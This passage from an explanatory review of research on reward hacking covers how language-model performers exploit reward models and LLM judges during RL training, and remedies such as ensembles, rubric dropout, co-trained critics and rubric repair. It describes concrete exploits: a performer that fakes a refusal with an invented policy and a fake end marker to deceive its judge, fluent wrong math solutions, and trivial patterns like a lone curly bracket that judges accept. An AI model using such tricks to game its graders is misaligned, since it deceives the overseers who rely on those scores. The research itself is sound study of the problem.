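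Noise alone can't easily explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues show that if the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then answers with higher scores are always better on average. When quality and noise vary equally, each extra point of score brings, on average, half a point of quality. Such noise slows progress but can't reverse it. They think the fall came mainly from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model trained on answers in which longer was better may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

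Noise in the teacher's judgements can also turn into bias in a trained reward model. The random mistakes affect what the reward model learns, and once its weights are fixed, it gives the same answer the same wrong score every time. The performer can learn to exploit that error like any other bias. More labels reduce this problem, which may partly explain why the amount of data limits how far training can safely go.

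Real judges have many biases at once, and true quality is usually unknown, so Wang and colleagues planted known biases in the reward. Their performer was Qwen3-4B, and their judge was a prompted Qwen3.5-27B. A second copy of the judge checked for one feature and added 0.5 to the score if it was present. The features were particular words, a blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. They tested each feature on instruction-following and on medical questions, and the performer hacked the reward in six of the eight settings. In the other two, it may have produced the rewarded feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

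Hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It began earlier when the feature already tended to appear in successful answers. Wang and colleagues measured this tendency over the first 60 steps with an *odds ratio*, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers and below 1 if less common.

| Planted bias, instruction-following | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
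|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Training that rewards good answers also rewards any other features those answers have, which would explain the pattern, though there were only six runs. Hacking still did harm when it started late. The performer scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias.

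### Weak and strong rubric judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) tested judges with the biases they already had. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The weak judge was GPT-4o mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also marked the performer's answers throughout training, but its marks did not affect the reward. On the untrained performer's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

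Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits that were wrong, with each criterion weighted as in the rubric. For example, if the judge credits 100 new criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

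| Judge | Domain | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | Between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | Between 19% and 28%, with no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, then, most of the performer's apparent progress in medicine late in training was false credit. This would have been hard to foresee from an ordinary test, because before training GPT-4o mini wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 39%, which covers only newly credited criteria, but those are the ones that matter for training because they are where the performer is changing.

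The results were similar on HealthBench, which does not use the panel. The performer trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge kept improving and finished at 0.316.

The researchers sorted 53,447 cases where the judge wrongly gave credit by cause. In 36%, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea in place of the required one. An answer to the chest-pain question could earn credit for "lists the signs of heart trouble" by naming one sign, or by advising the user to see a doctor. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three causes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

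A developer without an expensive panel can use the *self-internalization gap*, which requires only the performer's own probabilities. The developer puts the rubric in the performer's prompt, samples several answers, and measures how likely the performer would have been to write them without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\text{average of }\frac{1}{|o|}\Big[\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x,C)\Big]$$

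Here $C$ is the rubric, $o$ is an answer written with the rubric in view, and $|o|$ is its length in tokens. A value of −0.1 means that each token is typically about 10% less likely without the rubric. A value close to zero means that the performer already answers much as it would with the rubric.

In all four main runs, this measure followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. Under the weak judge, it levelled off or worsened midway through training, while the judge's reward kept rising almost to the end. The performer had stopped learning the rubric and was getting better at earning the judge's reward. The researchers ran each setting only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

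The strong judge prevented much of the false credit but couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. The panel of three models compared the untrained model's answers with the performer's answers after medical training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained performer on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the *untrained* model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

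In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to errors it should avoid. Listing the facts a good answer includes is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead. During training the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. A performer trained this way might answer the chest-pain question by listing every sign of heart trouble, along with a dozen unlikely diseases and two invented facts. The imbalance is a plausible cause of the decline, but the researchers didn't test this by changing the weights.

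The self-internalization gap wouldn't show this problem, because it measures the performer against a version of itself that follows the rubric, and following the rubric made the answers worse.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons before scoring should be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), using a design like that of Gao and colleagues. The gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges on those scores. Some learned to predict the score directly. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then improved through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three performers, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

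Performers exploited the non-reasoning judges at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while the gold judge's scores fell. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the gold judge prevented the exploitation.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But the best-scoring performer, a Llama model, had learned to deceive the gold judge. The researchers discovered this by reading its answers. The scores alone would have made reasoning look like a solution. When a user asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the performer refused, citing a platform policy against writing text. It then inserted a marker to suggest that its answer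 had ended, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a policy that banned this particular request. The researchers found the same strategy in all of the 100 or so examples they checked.

Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to include a warning about this trick didn't help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that compares models' answers in pairs. The Llama performer beat the benchmark's baseline in about 90% of creative writing comparisons, which placed it above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. A version trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs scored 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%.

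How well a judge agreed with the gold judge before training didn't predict how highly the gold judge would rate the performers trained against it. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, or 89.7 with rubrics. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning scored only 85.9, but it was the only one to produce performers that the gold judge rated highly. Reasoning judges that had never imitated the gold judge's reasoning scored 85.1 and 86.0, and performers learned to exploit them without earning high ratings from the gold judge.

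One explanation is that the small judge learned the gold judge's weaknesses as well as its strengths. Tricks that had fooled only the small judge stopped working, and the tricks that still worked fooled both. If so, a reward model that reproduces its teacher more faithfully could steer the performer towards answers that fool the teacher too. Developers who rely on the same teacher to check the result would then think the training had succeeded.

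### Convincing wrong answers

Mathematics makes this kind of failure easier to measure because every answer is either right or wrong. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (October 2026) trained Qwen2.5 performers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. A prompted judge saw each problem and solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the solution was right. The reward was based on how much more likely the judge was to answer "Yes" than "No". Wang tested 12 combinations of performer and judge, and ran a control in which the reward came from the correct answers. The table shows results for the control and the six combinations with Qwen2.5 judges, as percentages on 200 new problems.

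| Source of reward | Performer | Correct at start | Correct after 150 steps | Accepted by the judge, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B judge | 0.5B | 33 | 9 | 68 to 100 |
| 3B judge | 0.5B | 33 | 25 | 57 to 91 |
| 7B judge | 0.5B | 33 | 33 | 47 to 58 |
| Correct answers | 0.5B | 33 | 32 | – |
| 1.5B judge | 1.5B | 61 | 43 | 78 to 99 |
| 3B judge | 1.5B | 61 | 59 | 69 to 90 |
| 7B judge | 1.5B | 61 | 61 | 66 to 78 |
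| Correct answers | 1.5B | 61 | 65 | – |

No judge detectably improved accuracy, and the weaker ones severely reduced it. In a larger test on 500 problems, the control, which rewarded correct answers, raised the 1.5-billion-parameter performer's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so that performer's failure to improve under the judges came from their reward. The smaller performer gained only 2.2 points in the control, which could be chance, so it might not have improved in so short a run under any reward.

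The accepted errors were ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one example, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The performer sets out each step correctly, then gives the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepts the solution.

In 11 of the 12 combinations, the share of correct answers during training rose at first, in one case from 51% to 74%, which could easily have convinced a developer that the runs were working. These answers were sampled with some randomness. When Wang checked four combinations by having the performer always pick its most likely next word, accuracy had barely changed. The performer had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers it already favoured. The early rise had the same cause under the correct-answer reward, so it isn't a sign of hacking either.

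In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own judgements of mathematics solutions. The share of solutions that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Zhou argues that a judge shown a finished answer without a reference rates its plausibility, which is easier to improve than its correctness. Other models also accepted many of the wrong solutions. Judges from three model families passed 55% of them even when all the judges had to agree.

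Wang found less transfer. Wrong answers that fooled the smallest Qwen judge almost never fooled a Llama judge, but those that fooled the larger Qwen judges sometimes did. Errors that get past a better judge may be more convincing in general. A second judge is therefore a useful check on a weak teacher, but probably less useful on a strong one.

### Which flaw does the performer exploit first?

Judges have far more flaws than a performer ever exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, showed in November that the first one can be predicted before training. A flaw matters only if the performer writes the kind of answer that triggers it and the judge then accepts that answer. They call the product of the two rates *exposure*:

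$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting performer's answers that fit the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of problems on which it accepts the pattern as a correct answer. The result is how many times per step the performer can expect to be rewarded for the pattern.

The researchers studied 14 tricks for getting a mathematics judge to accept an answer that contains no mathematics. Two of them were to write only an opening curly bracket and to write only the words "Thought process:". In one run, with a prompted Qwen2.5-7B as the judge and 256 answers per step, the figures were:

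| Pattern | Share of the performer's answers | Share the judge accepts | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curly bracket | 2.46% | 69% | 256 × 0.0246 × 0.69 ≈ 4.3 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 256 × 0.0066 × 0.86 ≈ 1.5 |

Exposure predicted that the performer would exploit the bracket first, whereas a developer who tested only the judge would have worried more about "Thought process:". The researchers expected the performer to start exploiting the bracket around step 62, with a likely range of 33 to 117, and it started at step 40. "Thought process:" followed at step 50 and had replaced the bracket by the end of the run. Once most answers in a group use the same trick, GRPO compares them mainly with one another, so a trick that the judge accepts more often becomes more common. Exposure therefore predicts the first trick, and the judge's acceptance rate helps predict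 which one replaces it.

Of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges, 12 ended in exploitation. The first trick the performer exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of these runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. Six further runs, including the one in the table, had only two planted tricks, and ranking them by exposure gave a different order from ranking them by one of exposure's two factors. In all six, the performer first exploited the trick with the higher exposure.

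All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. When the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$ in these experiments. The advantage is 1.87 when $q$ is 20%, which was typical for hard problems, and 0.69 when $q$ is 65%, which was typical for easy ones. On a hard problem a trick may be the only thing that earns a reward, so training reinforces it strongly.

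The weak point of this study is that the researchers had to plant the tricks by first fine-tuning the performer on examples of them. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original performer fitted any of the 14 patterns, and without planting there was no exploitation within 300 steps. Planting the tricks makes the test of cause and effect convincing, but the study doesn't show how often such tricks arise naturally.

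The same calculation could be applied to answers about chest pain. Suppose 10% of the performer's answers end with "see a doctor if you're worried", and the judge wrongly accepts 40% of these as listing the signs of heart trouble. Another 1% cite an invented study, and the judge accepts 90% of these. With 256 answers per step, the first flaw produces about ten false rewards per step and the second about two. The first is therefore the one to fix before training starts, even though the judge catches it a larger share of the time.

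### The judge's accuracy, or its lead over the performer?

Reward hacking may depend on the judge alone or on how the judge compares with the performer, which matters to a developer whose judge is the weaker of the two. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) take the second view in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, writing that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". If they are right, a judge that is safe with a weak performer should become unsafe with a strong one. The other view is that the judge's own accuracy determines how fast and how far a performer can fool it.

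Wang designed the 12 combinations to compare the two. The judge's accuracy was its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The gap between judge and performer was

$$\text{gap}=\log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}}-\log\frac{\text{acc}}{1-\text{acc}}$$

where acc is the performer's accuracy before training. A larger gap means that the judge is further ahead. To measure hacking, Wang took the wrong answers that the judge would have rejected at the start and calculated what share of them it now accepted.

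The 3-billion-parameter judge had an AUC of 0.844 and a gap of 2.40 when paired with the smaller performer. The 7-billion-parameter judge had an AUC of 0.873, but a gap of only about 1.5 with the larger performer. The smaller performer was fooling its judge on half of those wrong answers by about step 26, while the larger one took until about step 90. Late in training, the shares were 82% and 41%. This is the opposite of what would be expected if the gap mattered most, and a second planned comparison had the same result.

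Across all 12 combinations, more accurate judges were less deeply fooled. The correlation was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. For the gap it was −0.30, with an interval that included zero. This looks like a win for the judge's accuracy, but 12 combinations can't settle the question, for several reasons:

- There were only two performers. The gap is the judge's accuracy on a logarithmic scale minus a fixed number for each performer, so for any one performer the two measures rank the judges identically. Everything that separates them comes from the difference between those two performers.
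- The interval for the difference between the two correlations ran from −0.95 to 0.00, so it didn't rule out that they were equally good.
- The combinations shared judges and performers. They don't count as 12 independent tests, and the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest.
- Only one judge was smaller than its performer. It solved problems about as well as the performer did and came from a different model family. The judge in the comparison run was already fooled on 96.5% of the relevant answers, so there was almost no room for a worse result.

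The gap account is mainly a claim about judges that are weaker than their performers, a case these experiments hardly cover. Kenton and colleagues tested this case on competition-style mathematics, with a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as the performer and the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. The performer soon became better than the judge at solving the problems. With ordinary training on the judge's verdicts, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Replacing the judge with a still weaker one sped up the hacking. But a weaker judge is both less accurate and further behind the performer, so this result fits either account.

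A cleaner test keeps the judge fixed and changes the performer. Gao and colleagues compared performers of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. In the rubric experiments with GPT-4o mini, performers of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all started near 39% wrong credit in medicine and rose by about 25 points. Both results suggest that the judge's accuracy matters more than the performer's size. But neither study established that its largest performer was better than the judge at the task, so a threshold could still exist above the sizes they tried.

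Accuracy on ordinary answers can't be the whole explanation either. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge fine-tuned to check mathematics with the model it came from. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the performer's normal answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but performers exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted the curly bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. The outcome seems to depend on the judge's accuracy on answers that the performer could start to write, which depends on both models. Wang's AUC may have worked fairly well because the errors in those experiments were ordinary wrong solutions, much like the ones in the test.

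### How far the evidence reaches

Only some of these experiments used a trained reward model of the kind a developer would build from a teacher's judgements.

| Study | Source of the reward | Performer (parameters) | Check on true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Trained reward models | 1.2B and 6B | Larger reward model |
| Aouad and colleagues | Trained reward models | 4B | Larger reward model |
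| Liu and colleagues | Judges trained on a larger judge's scores, some also on its reasoning | 4B to 8B | The larger judge, then reading the answers |
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Prompted judges with rubrics | 7B to 32B | Three stronger judges |
| Wang and colleagues | Prompted judge with a planted bias | 4B | The same judge without the bias |
| Wang | Prompted judges | 0.5B and 1.5B | Correct answers |
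| Lyu and colleagues | Prompted and fine-tuned judges | 1.5B | Correct answers |
| Kenton and colleagues | Prompted judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Correct answers |

Hacking appeared with both trained reward models and prompted teachers, so a developer can't avoid it by choosing one over the other. No experiment here compared a reward model with its prompted teacher on the same task to see which lasted longer. In Ye and Benton's experiments, a reward model built from written critiques lasted longer than a score-only one. None of the experiments here used that kind of model, though Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges come close.

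Most of the performers were small, which probably affects how they hack more than whether they do. Performers with 32 billion parameters and Gemini-class performers also exploited their judges. Small performers seem to find tricks by chance, and Lyu and colleagues' performer almost never found one without help. A more capable performer could write a wider range of misleading answers from the start, and might work out what the judge rewards. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their formulas might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

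The short training runs also limit what these results can show. Wang's runs lasted 150 to 250 steps, and Lyu and colleagues' main runs lasted 300. The scores of the Llama performer that learned to invent policies rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps. A short trial run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a longer one will be safe.

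## How can the reward model be kept useful as the performer changes?

Benchmarks such as RewardBench rate a reward model by how accurately it ranks pairs of answers. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (the "teacher" is the reward model), Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that even if a reward model ranks every pair correctly, the performer learns slowly when the answers it is likely to write all get nearly the same score. The best reward model therefore depends on the performer, which changes throughout training.

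### Accurate but flat

The theorem uses the *reward variance*, which measures how far apart the scores of the performer's own answers are:

$$V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the performer's answers to question $x$. Each answer counts in proportion to how often the performer writes it, so scores for answers it never writes don't matter. Let $V$ be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training questions. Training then needs time at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$ to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. With a thousandth of the variance, this minimum time is ten times as long. The same limit applies to the time needed to raise true quality. When the scores barely differ, the gradient is small, and Razin and colleagues show that it also can't grow quickly.

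Suppose two reward models score four answers to the chest-pain question. The last two columns show how often the performer writes each answer before training and much later.

| Answer | True quality | Model A | Model B | Before training | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is reflux | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 60% | 0% |
| Probably reflux, with no other cause named | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 30% | 0% |
| Probably reflux, with the signs of heart trouble | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 10% | 95% |
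| The same, with a question about age and medicines | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0% | 5% |

Model A ranks all six pairs correctly, while Model B gets one pair wrong and ties another. But before training, the reward variance is about 850 times as high under B (0.038) as under A (0.000045). The simplest form of policy gradient changes the weight behind each answer by the answer's probability times the gap between its score and the average score. For the answer that lists the signs of heart trouble, that is 0.1 × 0.015 = 0.0015 under A and 0.1 × 0.57 = 0.057 under B. Although B also wrongly discourages the "probably reflux" answer more than the flat diagnosis, true quality at first rises almost ten times as fast under B as under A.

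Later in training, the advantage shifts from B to A. B gives the same score to the two answers the performer still writes, so it gives no signal for further training, while A's scores for them differ by 0.28.

In experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter performer, Razin and colleagues treated a large reward model as the true standard and made a flattened copy that kept its rankings but narrowed the gaps between scores, lowering their variance. The flattened copy improved the performer more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the performer's answer pairs correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, a less accurate reward model worked better than the true standard. With longer training, its benefit levelled off sooner, and reward hacking could then reverse it. Higher variance also makes the performer learn the reward model's mistakes faster. One public reward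 model had the highest variance for every performer tested, and training with it raised its own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best performer.

GRPO divides by the spread of scores, which would scale A's tiny gaps up to normal size. A flat reward model may therefore make GRPO's updates noisy instead of small. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO.

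### Why a fixed reward model goes stale

The same experiments show how much a reward model depends on the answers it learned from. A reward model trained only on the performer's pairs had a reward variance of 0.63 and correctly ranked 66% of the performer's pairs and 63% of pairs from other models. One trained on none of the performer's pairs had a variance of 0.31 and correctly ranked 59% of the performer's pairs and 76% of pairs from other models. A developer who chose between them by accuracy on other models' answers would have picked the worse reward model for this performer.

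Training the reward model on the performer's answers helps only while the performer still writes similar ones. Once the performer has learned to admit doubt, a reward model that mainly detects overconfidence gives nearly every answer a high score.

A stale reward model predicts its teacher's judgements poorly, and training it on new judgements from the teacher can correct this. But if the teacher overlooks heart trouble, a reward model that matches the teacher perfectly will overlook it too. The table separates these two kinds of error.

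| Remedy | Errors in the copy | Errors in the teacher | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh teacher labels | Corrects them | Copies them again | New labels and a new reward model each round |
| Ensemble of reward models | Reduces those the models don't share | Leaves them | Several reward models to train and run |
| KL penalty | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Less room to improve |
| Rubric dropout | No copy in the tests | Makes single criteria harder to exploit | Almost none |
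| Critic trained alongside the performer | Keeps critiques up to date | Corrects only what an outside score reveals | Longer training |
| Rubric repair | No copy in the tests | Corrects missing and vague criteria | Many model calls per question |
| Debate | No copy in the tests | Corrects errors that a critic can point out | Slower, more delicate training |

### Fresh labels from the teacher

The obvious remedy is to retrain the reward model on the teacher's judgements of the performer's current answers, as Ye and Benton did with written critiques. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, a performer with 410 million parameters wrote 1,000 pairs of answers, a reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled them, and a much smaller reward model learned from the labels and trained the performer.

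Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but some remained after the fourth. For most methods, performance improved little after three rounds. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives, such as using only the latest labels. This takes more computation, since the four reward models are trained on 10,000 pairs in total instead of 4,000. Restarting the performer from its original weights each round was the safest choice, but it limited how far the performer could improve. Performers that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

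The 7-billion-parameter model both supplied the labels and measured the results, so the teacher's errors could not be detected. The experiment shows that fresh labels make the reward model a closer copy of the teacher. If the teacher overlooked heart trouble, each round of labels would make the reward model reproduce that error more faithfully.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, avoided collecting new labels by assuming that the trained performer's answers are better than its earlier ones. They trained the reward model on these assumed preferences, then trained the performer again. The length-adjusted win rate of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on AlpacaEval rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model.

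The assumption that the new performer's answers are better than the old one's fails if the performer has learned to exploit errors in the reward model. Its new answers are then worse, and the update would train the reward model to prefer them more strongly. Shi and colleagues kept only performers that improved on the previous version and discarded pairs in which the new answer scored much lower than the old one. But both checks relied on the old reward model, whose errors the performer may have learned to exploit.

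### Ensembles and KL penalties

If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one overrates may get an accurate score from the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) proposed ensembles for this reason. Suppose three reward models give a self-praising reflux answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and a careful answer 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The self-praising answer has the higher average, 0.70 to 0.67, but the careful answer has the higher minimum, 0.6 to 0.3. Using the minimum as the reward is more cautious, but it means one overly strict model can give a good answer a low reward.

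Running three reward models takes about three times as much compute as running one. Developers can instead average the models' weights and run a single model. Either way, combining models mainly removes errors that they don't share. If the teacher overlooks heart trouble, reward models trained on its labels will all learn to overlook it too. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper in which Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

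A KL penalty limits the harm from both kinds of error without correcting the reward model's scores. It also limits how much the performer can improve, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked no better than stopping training early.

### Dropping parts of the rubric

A performer can exploit a rubric because the same criteria earn reward at every step. If a tidy summary always satisfies "well organised", training reinforces tidy summaries whether or not the advice is good. Rubric dropout, a method from Yang, Guo and colleagues, ignores a random share of each rubric's criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns reward only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many ways usually still scores well.

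The method has to score all the answers in a GRPO group against the same shortened rubric. Otherwise, one chest-pain answer might lose reward for omitting the heart signs while another omitted them without penalty. The judge still marks every criterion, so the method needs no extra calls.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They checked the results on benchmarks outside the training data using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter performer, both its best score and its average over steps 400 to 600.

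| Share of criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard: best | HealthBench-Hard: late | ResearchQA: best | ResearchQA: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout's largest late gains were 7 points on ResearchQA with this performer and 3 points on HealthBench-Hard with a 4-billion-parameter one. Dropout barely changed the best scores, so it mainly slowed the decline that followed. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter performer still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none on HealthBench-Hard. The researchers ran each setting once, so the smaller differences could be chance.

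Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria both reward a tidy layout and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises that to 50%, and doing so further improved the late scores at every model size.

A rival method gives more weight to the criteria on which the performer's answers differ most. It scored 27.0 on the medical test late in training, below the 28.2 for no intervention, even though Razin and colleagues' theorem might seem to support it. Those criteria may be the ones the performer is learning to exploit, in which case the extra weight would speed up the hacking.

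Dropout doesn't change the rubric or the judge. If no criterion covers the disputed antacid dose, dropping other criteria can't make the reward penalise false certainty about it.

### Critics trained alongside the performer

The teacher's critiques can become stale too. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to shop online, do simulated household tasks, run simulated experiments and answer questions by searching. The performer attempted a task and received a score from the task's own scoring system. A critic then wrote eight critiques, and the performer tried again with each. GRPO trained the performer on the scores of its new attempts and the critic on how much its critiques had helped.

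For a critique that raised the score from $s_0$ to $s_1$, the critic's reward was

$$g=\ln\frac{1-s_0+0.1}{1-s_1+0.1}$$

Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 gives the critic a reward of 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 gives 0.29. The critic is therefore still rewarded for finding small faults once the performer is good. The table shows results for a performer with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Shopping | Household | Science | Search |
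|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| With a frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| With a critic trained alongside | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |

On the science tasks, the performer scored more than 10 points lower with the frozen critic than with no critic. The performer's mistakes had changed during training. On the shopping tasks, 62% of the updated critic's critiques early in training gave only general guidance. Late in training, only 9% did, and 42% identified precise errors. The whole method took 11% to 25% longer than ordinary GRPO.

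*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to creative writing and research reports, which can't be scored automatically. A 120-billion-parameter judge rated whether each critique identified a real weakness, whether the performer followed it, and whether that part of the answer improved. An 8-billion-parameter critic was trained on these ratings. The performer then learned through DPO to prefer its revised answers to its originals.

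The performer started at 72.33 on a writing benchmark. It reached 75.41 with critiques from the 120-billion-parameter model itself, 75.96 with the small trained critic, and 76.72 when the researchers updated the critic and performer in turn over three rounds. On 36 of 50 prompts, annotators preferred the results of updating both; on five, they preferred the results from the critic trained once. Critics trained for other performers helped less, and one trained for a smaller Llama model raised the score only to 74.62. The best critic, like the best reward model, therefore depends on the performer.

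In both studies the reward didn't come from the critiques, so they show that critiques become less useful as the performer changes, but only suggest that reward models built from critiques do too. Training the critic can correct only those teacher errors that the outside score detects. If the judge doesn't give a higher score for a warning about heart trouble, the critic gets no reward for suggesting one. Li, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a biased outside reward could mislead both models.

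### Repairing the rubric before training

A developer can look for errors in the teacher's rubric before the performer exploits them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital gives it full marks. Their method repeats four steps:

1. An attacking model writes a bad answer that should satisfy every criterion.
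2. A verifier confirms that it gets full marks, and a quality judge confirms that it has a serious fault.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
4. The researchers' system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria have survived.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds and ends early if it produces no more repairs. For the chest-pain question, a repair might require the answer to name the signs of heart trouble, so that "see a doctor if you're worried" no longer earns credit.

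On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics favoured the better answer 77.09% of the time, compared with 70.11% for rubrics written in one go. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing a real bad answer. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

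Performers trained with the repaired rubrics had the best results on 13 of 15 measures. A 3-billion-parameter performer had a length-adjusted win rate of 24.34% with repaired rubrics, compared with 18.18% with unrepaired ones. The difference was much smaller for a stronger 4-billion-parameter performer, at 42.43% compared with 41.73%. The researchers didn't track reward hacking over a long training run, so the evidence that repair prevents it is indirect.

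This remedy can correct the teacher's standard, but only where the quality judge detects the fault. In the main experiments, the same Gemini model served as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If that model hasn't learned that heart trouble can feel like reflux, it is likely to miss the omission in all four roles. The attacker's tricks may also differ from those the performer is likely to find, which the exposure calculation by Lyu and colleagues is meant to predict.

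### Training by debate

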